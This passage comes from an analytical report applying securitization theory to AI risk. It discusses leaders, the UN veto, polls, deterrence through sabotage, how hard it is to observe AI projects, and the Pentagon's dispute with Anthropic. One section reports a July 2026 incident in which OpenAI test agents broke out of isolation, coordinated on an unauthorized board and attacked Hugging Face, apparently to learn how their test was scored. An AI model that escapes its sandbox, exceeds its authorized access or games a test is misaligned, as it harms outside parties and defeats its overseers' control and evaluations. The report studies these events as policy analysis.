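Company heads, unlike outside researchers, can stop a project. They need the acceptance of their boards and investors, but not a parliamentary vote. But the measure binds only their own company. The day after these two statements, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled Ergo, a large model that anyone could download and modify. Altman and Brockman had already acknowledged this problem when they asked for shared standards so that careful developers would not fall behind.

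Any company may also delay for six weeks for any reason. The delay breaks no rule, so Buzan and his co-authors would not call it an emergency measure. Floyd might still count it as a successful securitization, because Anthropic changed its behavior and gave the threat as its reason.

These speakers would find it hardest to justify the measures at the top of the escalation ladder. A chief executive who urged his government to sabotage a foreign laboratory would be asking it to remove a competitor, and most listeners would notice.

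### Presidents and their agencies

On one view, which Floyd traces to the German jurist Carl Schmitt, a head of government hardly needs an audience, because the executive has the authority to decide both that there is an emergency and how to respond. Floyd doubts that many securitizations now take this form.

American law gives the president much of this authority. Under the National Emergencies Act, only the president can declare a national emergency, which lets the president use powers that Congress has written into other laws. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. Presidents have also ordered airstrikes without asking Congress first, as Donald Trump did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Of all the possible speakers, an American president has the most standing, the smallest enabling audience and the widest choice of measures.

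Trump has used that position to promote AI. In September 2026 he dismissed calls for guardrails, and on September 29 he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). For now the two terms have the same legal meaning. In October he posted that the White House regards anyone who keeps using the old term as "THE ENEMY". In November he told states that they would become rich if they accepted the technology, according to a report on his posts by the celebrity news site RadarOnline (*Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

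The new vocabulary makes a securitizing move against superintelligence harder to state. Yudkowsky and MIRI use "superintelligence" to mean a future machine that would kill everyone. American officials who follow the order now use almost the same word for a customer service chatbot, and for a technology the president wants more of. In that vocabulary, a warning that superintelligence threatens humanity sounds like an attack on a national industry.

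On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments to controls and audits for the most advanced models. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter think such promises may eventually influence what courts and regulators consider reasonable conduct. By signing, the president acknowledged that the companies' models need controls, but the accord left the companies to apply those controls themselves, which is close to the opposite of an emergency measure.

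Security agencies have standing because they know things that other people cannot check. Their main audience is the government they serve, and once it agrees, they can carry out espionage and sabotage, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A leader can also borrow their authority and exaggerate what they told him. Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Strong reports that the committee which assessed intelligence for ministers had called the information patchy and sporadic, and that MI5, the domestic security service, had advised Blair that Iraq lacked the capacity to threaten Britain directly. Blair seems to have believed what he wrote, but his public case left out how weak the evidence was. Claims about a secret training run would invite the same abuse, since voters cannot inspect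 a foreign data center either.

The Trump administration has given its agencies a different threat to work on. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). RadarOnline quotes Trump as saying its task is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The Justice Department launched its own task force in November. It will guard against foreign states, transnational criminal organizations and fraudsters who might compromise American systems, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

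Both bodies therefore treat American AI as something to protect. In the theory's terms, the AI project is now a candidate referent object, and the threat is whoever might steal or manipulate it. An agency that accepts this claim has a reason to defend data centers at home, and could also cite it to justify action against one abroad.

### A senator declares an emergency

A legislature is usually the audience, because it can vote to grant the mandate. Its members can also make claims of their own. On December 2, 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. Curi (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that Sanders planned to argue that human survival was at stake. His prepared remarks cited Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Amodei, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 scientists.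 His speech brought claims that researchers and company heads had made for years to a body that could legislate on them.

Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, compared the speech to someone loudly declaring bankruptcy in a crowded office. Austin's passer-by, who smashes a bottle on a ship and names it without the authority to do so, makes the same mistake. But Sanders said that AI was an emergency "in my view" and asked Congress to act, so he did not claim the president's power. The speech would have misfired as a formal declaration, but it was complete as a securitizing move because Sanders presented a threat to the human species, an urgent need to act and a measure that would avert the danger.

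In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would create a federal AI department. Companies would have to suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements, and they could never build superintelligence. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the government could break up companies that violated the law, and courts could send their executives to prison for decades. These penalties are severe, but Sanders wants Congress to impose them through ordinary legislation.

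The bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September, and no vote followed the speech. Sanders's prospects improve in January because the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and he expects to lead a committee that can hold hearings. A Democratic majority would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

Sanders also spoke of threats to the economy, jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being, along with the future of humanity. This may win him votes, because a senator who cares only about jobs can support the bill without believing that AI might kill everyone. But if the bill passed, that would not mean Congress had accepted the claim about extinction.

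### The Security Council and the veto

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether something threatens international peace, and it may then order sanctions or authorize military action on behalf of the UN's members. When a government brings a claim of such a threat to the Council, the Council is the audience. If it accepts the claim, it becomes a securitizing actor itself, with far more authority than the government.

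Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. They could tell its members about a danger, but only governments can vote on a resolution. A resolution passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it.

Britain wanted a second Security Council resolution to support the invasion of Iraq but never secured the nine votes it needed. The French threat of a veto was therefore not decisive, although British ministers blamed France. In a YouGov poll, 70% of British voters rejected the French position. Blair joined the invasion without the resolution, though the Council's refusal made the war harder to justify.

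With AI, the veto would matter more than the nine votes. If the other fourteen members of the Council agreed that a training run in Nevada threatened humanity, the United States could still veto the resolution, and China could do the same for a site in Inner Mongolia. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is proposing a peaceful settlement, but not when it is ordering sanctions or force. Other states could not abolish the veto, because any change to the Charter needs the agreement of all five permanent members.

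China, Russia and the United States, the three countries that Sears thought capable of destroying humanity, can all veto action by the Security Council. A permanent member could also use its veto to protect an ally, or a country where its own companies had built data centers. The Council could therefore act only against projects in states that have neither a permanent seat nor a permanent member's protection, and those states seldom have the most advanced AI.

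The permanent members of the Security Council could still restrain themselves together, and the United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI. But the Council cannot force restraint on any of them. A government that wanted to strike a site in a permanent member's territory would have to claim self-defense, as MIRI's draft treaty does, and persuade its allies and its own public rather than the Council.

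### Worry about AI and support for emergency measures

Americans are worried about AI, and some of that worry is about human survival. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a Gallup poll, 70% opposed building AI data centers in their area, and nearly half were "strongly opposed". At the midterms, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development.

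The votes are harder to interpret than Sanders suggested when he called them "an unmistakable message" to Congress. The Gallup result concerns data centers in the respondent's own area, where one may strain the electricity supply, use a great deal of water or spoil the view, so someone who thinks AI is harmless could still oppose one. The local measures are also ordinary politics, since voters used the ballot to decide what companies may build.

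Politico's result is the better measure of whether people accept that AI threatens human survival, and two thirds is a large share for a danger that nobody has experienced. But "at least a moderate risk" combines people who are mildly concerned with people who expect a catastrophe, and the result doesn't show what either group wants the government to do.

Neither poll measured support for emergency measures such as sabotage or airstrikes, and worry about a threat does not imply that support. In the Iraq polls, a majority of Britons saw a threat, but most of them opposed the war until its final week. Both AI polls also covered only Americans, but an attack on a foreign data center would need at least the toleration of other publics, including the one under attack.

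### What governments write about AI

Official documents also show how governments have responded. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang compared policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including laws, executive orders and national strategies. Among them were the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

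They used semantic network analysis, which maps the terms that tend to appear near each other. After cleaning the texts and joining phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, they moved a 15-word window along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They kept the pairs that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and protected basic terms such as "AI" and "safety" from being filtered out. They then counted how many other terms each term connected to, and measured its influence by how well connected those neighbors were. They also ranked the terms most closely associated with "safety", or with *anquan*, a Chinese word that covers both safety and security.

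| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term (share of other terms it links to) | high risk (37%) | risk (39%) | *anquan* (29%) |
| Most influential term (score) | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | AI-generated content (0.484) |
| Closest associate of safety (score) | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

In Guo and Zhang's reading, the EU regulates AI as a product that needs a certificate before companies may sell it. American texts treat it as a system that has to work reliably in fields such as schools, hiring and finance, and Chinese texts treat it as a service that must not disturb social order. If they are right, a warning about "AI safety" would reach officials with different ideas of what they should keep safe, and the warning might have to be framed differently in each capital.

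They acknowledge that policy texts do not show how officials enforce the rules, and that they studied only three powers over a short period. The American texts they name include Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

The American result also rests on little evidence. The method moves a 15-word window through the text one word at a time, so a single occurrence of a word appears in 15 windows. In the published counts, "robustness" and "reliability", the two closest associates of "safety" in the American texts, each appear in exactly 15 windows, so each word probably occurs only once in the analyzed text. The scores also imply that the American network comes from about 2,000 windows, compared with about 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China. The European link between safety and health is much better supported, since "health" appears in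 975 windows.

A larger problem is that Guo and Zhang assume governments have securitized AI and ask why the results differ. Their findings could equally suggest that governments have not securitized it. Conformity assessments, sector rules and content labels are routine administration, and none of them requires a government to break its ordinary rules. By the Copenhagen School's standard, the three networks look like politicization, despite some alarming language.

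### How far each claim got

In early December 2026, the warnings from Amodei, Altman and Sanders were still securitizing moves. Many people had heard them and some agreed, but no body with the power to authorize emergency measures had accepted them as grounds for using that power. The same was true of Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes.

The 2023 extinction statement came closer to acceptance. Von der Leyen repeated it as head of the EU's executive, and the Politico poll suggests that many Americans would now agree with at least part of it. This is moral support for the claim that the danger exists, but nobody has turned it into formal support for a measure outside normal politics.

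The claim that foreign states and criminals endanger American AI has had the most institutional success. The president and the Justice Department made it themselves and could act on it with existing powers. The Justice Department's task force would probably satisfy Floyd, because officials cited the threat as their reason for changing what they do. Salter would want to see new powers, and Buzan and his co-authors would ask whether anyone had presented fraud or theft as a threat to the nation's survival.

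None of these claims led a government to take extraordinary measures against an AI project. Anthropic did delay its own model, and the companies that signed the White House accord promised to accept audits, but both steps were voluntary. This could change quickly if a president came to believe that a rival's project threatened the country. He could declare an emergency without a vote, and Blair's experience suggests that a reluctant public might come to support an attack as it began.

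## Which AI projects can be cast as existential threats?

People judge an AI project's owner before they look at its hardware. A data center in Norway and one in Xinjiang might hold the same chips, draw the same power and train the same kind of model. If a US president told Congress that the site in Xinjiang threatened the nation's survival, Congress would listen, but few would take the same claim about the Norwegian site seriously. Tanks near a border also frighten people only if they distrust the army that owns them, which is why the Dutch do not fear Belgian tanks.

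### Friends, enemies and the bomb

Nuclear weapons offer the best evidence on how much the owner matters. In *Identity and Securitization in the Democratic Peace* (2009), the political scientist Jarrod Hayes used the Copenhagen School's framework to compare how identity influenced the American responses to the nuclear programs of India and Iran. He was looking for a mechanism between pairs of countries that could explain the democratic peace, the observation that democracies hardly ever go to war with each other.

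India set off a nuclear device in 1974. In an interview published by Georgia Tech, Hayes said that Americans did not see this as a threat, because they relied on India's being a democracy to judge its intentions. An Indian nuclear threat against the United States made no sense to them, but an Iranian one did, "because Iran is not like us; they don't play by the same rules." According to a summary of his work by CIPS (2015), a research center at the University of Ottawa, people in democracies share an understanding of who "we" are and what "we" expect of each other. This makes it hard for leaders to present another democracy as a threat and easier to present a non-democracy as one.

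Hayes's book *Constructing National Security* extended the comparison to China. Reviewers at H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international history and security, found the argument significant. According to the forum's summary, the United States "securitized" its concerns with China and "desecuritized" them with India. The United States and India still quarrelled at times, though both were democracies, and Hayes gives a chapter to the Bangladesh war of 1971, when Washington sided with Pakistan against India.

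Hayes also considered whether a shared economic system could reassure people as a shared political one does. On the Oklahoma public radio station KGOU (2015), he said that as capitalists, Americans have more in common with the Chinese than with the Indians, whose economy leans further toward social democracy. But he argued that capitalism is closer to a zero-sum contest than democratic politics is, since a politician who loses an election can run again. American and Chinese AI laboratories use similar methods and sell similar products, but by Hayes's reasoning this similarity would reassure nobody, because the laboratories are competitors.

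Comparing India and Iran cannot isolate the effect of identity, since they differ in many other ways. India in 1974 had no missile that could reach America, and Iran's present government came to power in a revolution whose supporters held American diplomats hostage for more than a year. Friendly relations may explain as much as democracy does. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in the 1960s, when the country was a monarchy and an ally. Washington responded to the Indian test by tightening the rules on nuclear exports, which is ordinary politics and fits Hayes's account. Hayes also allows that democracies may shut out a nominally democratic state whose behavior departs from what they expect.

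For AI, his finding implies that projects in friendly states are tacitly exempt from being cast as existential threats. An American president would struggle to present a British or French laboratory as a threat to national survival. The exemption probably extends to the Gulf monarchies, which are not democracies but host American companies' data centers. Fear of losing control of AI ought to remove the exemption, since an AI that escaped from a French laboratory would be as dangerous as one that escaped from a Chinese one. Hendrycks and Khoja make this argument, writing that even allies would have reason for grave concern if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight. Hayes's work suggests that an ally would raise that concern privately instead of publicly calling the project an existential threat.

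A hostile great power is protected in a different way, by its ability to retaliate. American audiences readily believe that China is a threat, but that doesn't make an attack on China safe. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the 1960s and held back, whereas American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. An audience's willingness to see a country as a threat depends partly on the country's identity, but its strength limits what anyone dares to do about it. A strike is therefore most likely against an enemy that cannot retaliate very hard, which may not be the country with the most dangerous project.

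### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Critics of MAIM often object that it lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, so it more closely resembles the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. That comparison is better, but it does not fully hold either.

A country that wants a nuclear weapon has to make or obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Inspectors can weigh these materials, and an ordinary power station does not need uranium enriched to 90 percent. An AI cluster produces no comparable material that would reveal its purpose. The chips that might one day train a superintelligence are also used to translate documents and answer customer complaints, so owning them proves little about the owner's intentions.

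AGI might arrive without an event as detectable as a first nuclear test, which seismographs record on other continents. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable". He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail.

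He lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China. It could speed up economic growth, give one side more influence over the world's information, provide new military capabilities, escape human control or have downstream political effects. Only new military capabilities and loss of control easily fit the plot of a securitizing move. Faster growth abroad is gradual and has no obvious point of no return.

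Destroying facilities also achieves less against AI than against a nuclear program. Bombing an enrichment plant destroys the centrifuges and may bury the uranium. After a data center is bombed, copies of a trained model may survive on disks in another city, and its developers can look for other computers. A strike during training would set the developers back more than one afterwards. The speaker's proposed way out is therefore weakest after training, when the danger is easiest to demonstrate because only then can people see what the finished model does.

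Some scholars would drop the comparison. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, written for Perry World House, Dumbacher (2025) notes that strategists trying to understand a new technology compare it to electricity, chemical weapons and, above all, nuclear weapons. She expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape, as earlier innovations that do not work by physical force have done. If she is right, a leader who compares a foreign data center to a missile base is invoking fear of a technology that behaves differently.

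Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change as strategic realities do, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. That is true, but the doctrine came after Hiroshima, when people no longer had to rely on physicists to tell them what the bomb could do. AI has had no comparable demonstration.

### What a satellite cannot show

A large data center is hard to hide because satellites can photograph its cooling equipment, and its power lines and chip purchases leave records. But this evidence doesn't show what the chips are computing.

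Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Dan Hendrycks edits, bases its objection to MAIM on this gap. MAIM requires rivals to know when a project has become dangerous enough to sabotage, and Arnold thinks they would often be wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American sabotage would then provoke retaliation without having averted a threat. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence before anyone tried to stop it.

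He traces these errors partly to what intelligence agencies count. Chips, computing power and data centers are visible, but progress may come from better algorithms, new model architectures or more efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained for much less than comparable American ones. When it appeared in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

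AI could also advance too quickly for spies to keep up. In the fastest scenario Arnold considers, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Rivals who know this might attack early, because each would expect the other to strike first if it suspected a breakthrough.

Monitors would have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites, and more in Europe. He thinks China has the easier job, because security at Western laboratories is lax and Chinese companies have strong ties to a state that can watch its own citizens closely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that AI systems might one day verify what a dispersed project was doing, but Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

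Watching a rival can also provoke it. A spy who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may learn how to build superintelligence too, so the target cannot tell monitoring from theft. A government that feared sabotage would have reason to understate its progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. In their view, inspections, agreed warnings and a known sequence of escalating responses would make mistakes less likely than they are now. They also dispute the timing, writing that most projections put months or years between the full automation of AI research and the arrival of superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

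They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Courts also work with vague standards such as "reasonable". A state that misjudged the line would learn of its mistake through early, limited sabotage.

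This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it helps much less in judging whether a particular site is dangerous. The activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter is a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help, and from outside the building this could look just like the same fleet answering email. Inspectors could tell the difference, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept inspections mainly because of the threat of sabotage. States would therefore have to make the threat before they had the evidence to direct it at the right sites.

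They also suggest that a rival that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate would provide "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But owners without such intentions also have reasons to harden a site, especially now that Iranian missiles have hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. And a government may keep its laboratories secret to protect them from thieves.

Uncertainty is useful to someone making a securitizing move because critics cannot disprove claims about an AI project that the speaker cannot prove. Arnold describes a frightened government that can either wait for better information or attack because it thinks retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination. If the government believes that failing to detect a breakthrough would be fatal, even weak evidence may seem good enough, and doubt that would normally count against drastic action becomes a reason for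 it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an AI project did harm that its owner had not ordered. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

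Anyone who argues that an AI project is dangerous whatever its owner intends can now cite a real incident in which agents left their test environment, cooperated and attacked someone outside it. Before July, the speaker had to ask the audience to imagine one. The third of the Copenhagen School's facilitating conditions, the nature of the alleged threat, has therefore become more favorable to claims about loss of control.

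The incident was far from a threat to survival. The victim was a company, and the people involved handled the attack through disclosures, published investigations and a pause in some of OpenAI's training. To cast it as an existential threat, a speaker would have to persuade the audience that a more capable system would do the same thing on a much larger scale, which may be right but is a forecast.

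The order of events is relevant to Arnold's objection. The attack took place on July 11–13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. If the owner took a week to discover this, a foreign intelligence service watching the building by satellite is unlikely to have found out sooner. If escaped agents attacked a government's networks, that government might also mistake them for another state's hackers and retaliate against that state.

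The company's American nationality also matters because, by Hayes's reasoning, Americans and their allies would tend to see the incident as an accident at a familiar firm. If 700 agents from a Chinese laboratory had broken into an American company, many members of Congress would probably have called it an attack by China.

### A report and its headlines

Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, asks what the United States and China would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting that it will arrive. It considers four interpretations of China's policy and concludes that China's aims are a messy, still-developing mixture. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so.

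Chan (2026) went further in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a House of Representatives committee. He said that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI and wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology. Both accounts weaken the claim that China is bidding for dominance. They do not rule out an accident or a surprise, and Stokes warned that China might make a sudden breakthrough.

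One of Stokes's nine recommendations is a scenario exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project, which would explore when and how Washington might act. He also wants Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to set up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of such exercises that the RAND Corporation, a research organization, already runs under the name Day After AGI. Participants face an imagined crisis and discuss it under a simulated national security adviser. They resemble the small audience that, in securitization theory, would have to accept a real claim. An exercise could show how much evidence they would demand before approving sabotage, which no opinion poll has measured, but it could also get them used to the idea of sabotage.

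Timing would be one of the hardest things to rehearse. Stokes distinguishes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, or both have it. He admits the phases might blur together. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces papers in which experts debate whether the greatest risk lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. A strike would make most sense during that ambiguous period, when the evidence to justify it would be weakest.

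The press paid little attention to the exercise. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote that Stokes's idea was to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". Wilkins reported that, according to Stokes, a state that had fallen behind "could" try to sabotage the leader's AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented the same passage as something the United States "should" do. Both articles said that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, although he writes in his summary that he makes no judgment about whether it will emerge. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, then listed the report as a possible hazard.

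The headlines had some basis. TechRadar quotes a passage in which Stokes lists missiles and bombs as the final option and calls it "the most dangerous". 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, relays a *South China Morning Post* account of an online event on September 3, where Stokes reportedly said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. That goes further than listing an option, but it does not recommend a strike, and neither do any of his nine recommendations.

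Hayes's finding helps explain the reaction. Readers would have joked about a think tank that discussed bombing data centers in Canada, but they can imagine somebody bombing China's. Still, American commentators mostly rejected the idea. William Hartung, an arms analyst quoted by Guancha, said that a strike would risk war between two nuclear powers and that attacking data centers over uses they might never have would be extremely reckless. TechRadar's writer asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI. The writer added that if China could not be trusted with AGI, it might feel entitled to bomb American data centers, since only American companies had built models that "frequently escape testing and attack third parties".

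Chinese commentators called the report reckless. Guancha pointed out that a think tank report is not US government policy, but said that it poisoned the atmosphere and that technological competition was no reason to declare war. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell had later worked in the White House, and suggested that the idea might enter official policy in a similar way.

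The commentary also warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat". Global Times was objecting to such labeling, but it made a securitizing move of its own by presenting Washington's "Cold War fantasy" as a threat to the digital order. It called for open international cooperation on AI rather than emergency measures.

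### Six pairs of accuser and target

The table below applies the theory to six pairs of accuser and target. The judgments are this report's own application of the Copenhagen School's terms and do not come from securitization scholars or the proposals.

| Who accuses whom | Referent object | Audience | Likely acceptance | Available measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States against a Chinese project | The American state and its nuclear deterrent | The president's advisers, Congress, voters, allies | High for the threat, low for an open strike | Export controls, espionage, covert sabotage; missiles at the risk of nuclear war |
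| China against an American project | The Chinese state and Communist Party rule | The party leadership and the military | High if leaders believe superintelligence is possible | Espionage, theft of models, cyberattacks; missiles at the same risk |
| A great power against a cluster in a smaller state | The great power's own security | Its government and public, and the smaller state's allies | High if the host is an enemy, low if it is a friend | Sanctions, cutting off chips, pressure on the operator, airstrikes |
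| A treaty coalition against a non-member | Humanity | Member governments, neutral states | Fairly high among members, very low in the target | Embargoes, then sabotage or force under the treaty |
| A weak state against a great power | Its own survival, or humanity | Its public, other weak states, the United Nations | High at home, low where it matters | Protest, lawsuits, alliances, limited cyberattacks |
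| A government against its own company | National security or public safety | Officials, legislators, courts | Depends on the law and on the company's standing | Lost contracts, regulation, seizure, prosecution |

The United States and China would make almost the same claim about each other, that the other is making a bid for dominance, but China may have the easier case to argue. Arnold notes that all the major American laboratories have said they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence, while Chinese ones usually speak of national leadership in AI by 2030. An official in Beijing can quote the American chief executives, while an official in Washington has to infer a similar Chinese ambition from a mixed record that Stokes and Chan both read cautiously.

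In this rivalry, a threat can be called "existential" even if nobody would die, because, as Arnold points out, national security officials also use the word for the loss of a country's power. This broader meaning makes the claim easier to accept, since officials need only imagine decline, but decline is a weaker justification for starting a war. Each government would also insist that the other had struck first. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, so threatening sabotage is self-defense. RAND researchers they quote call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Public opinion in neutral countries would probably depend on whether the project had hurt anyone yet.

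The easiest physical target is a cluster in a smaller state with no nuclear weapons or powerful allies. Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria hit targets of this kind. But few such states could afford a frontier project unless a foreign company built it, so the cluster may belong to citizens of a great power. A government that wanted to stop work there could pressure the company, which would cost far less than an airstrike. If the company comes from a rival great power, bombing the site would be an attack on that rival's property and perhaps on its engineers.

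A treaty coalition is best placed to answer charges of favoritism, provided its members have already shut down their own large projects. It would also need to show that it applied the rule to everyone. If it tolerated a cluster in a friendly non-member state but threatened one in a hostile one, it would repeat the pattern Hayes describes, and outsiders would doubt that it was trying to protect humanity.

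Weak states can plausibly claim that a foreign AI project threatens their existence, but they have the least power to act on that claim. Chad or Paraguay would suffer as much as anyone if an American company lost control of a superintelligence, yet neither can influence the company's decisions. Their governments could raise the threat in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions cannot compel the United States to close a laboratory.

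A country can also be weak in AI but militarily strong. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that Russia might prefer preventive war if it gave up hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They assume that Russia would not believe American promises to use superintelligence peacefully. Moscow could then convince its own audience that a rival's project was an existential threat and back that claim with nuclear weapons. MAIM's language of mutual sabotage fits this case badly because Russia would have no comparable project for its rivals to threaten.

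### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can act against a domestic company without using military force or showing that the company threatens anyone's survival. In 2026, the US Defense Department used a national security law against an American AI company over restrictions the company had placed on its product.

The dispute began with a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation required military contractors and suppliers to cut commercial ties with the company. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain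 Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* says officials had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

In effect, the government moved Anthropic from one side of Hayes's line to the other. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, objected to this when she temporarily blocked the designation on March 26. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, she rejected the "Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded a potential adversary" for disagreeing with the government. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it could simply stop using Claude. The Week reported that the military was still using Claude at the time to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

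Lin made her ruling final on August 27 and called the designation "illegal and baseless". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it. She thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with real fear. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The government also kept discussing possible work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

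A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on September 25, voting two to one to uphold a separate order that excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems and contract work. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that because Anthropic could build its restrictions into the model through training, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly put safety limits on its product.

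The courts differed largely because they applied different laws. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the statute in the California case requires a bad motive, and the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none. The majority read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the basis for the other order, as requiring only a reasonable concern that the product was a risk. It also resolved doubts about the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The government could therefore exclude Anthropic without persuading the judges that it was an enemy.

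By the 1998 test, this was at most a partial securitization. The Pentagon's concern was the reliability of military operations, and nobody had to argue that the nation would perish. The Pentagon did break with its usual treatment of American suppliers, and one of the two courts accepted its reasons. Its claim was also unusual because it feared that Claude might refuse an order, whereas most people who warn about AI projects fear that they may escape human control or give a rival too much power.

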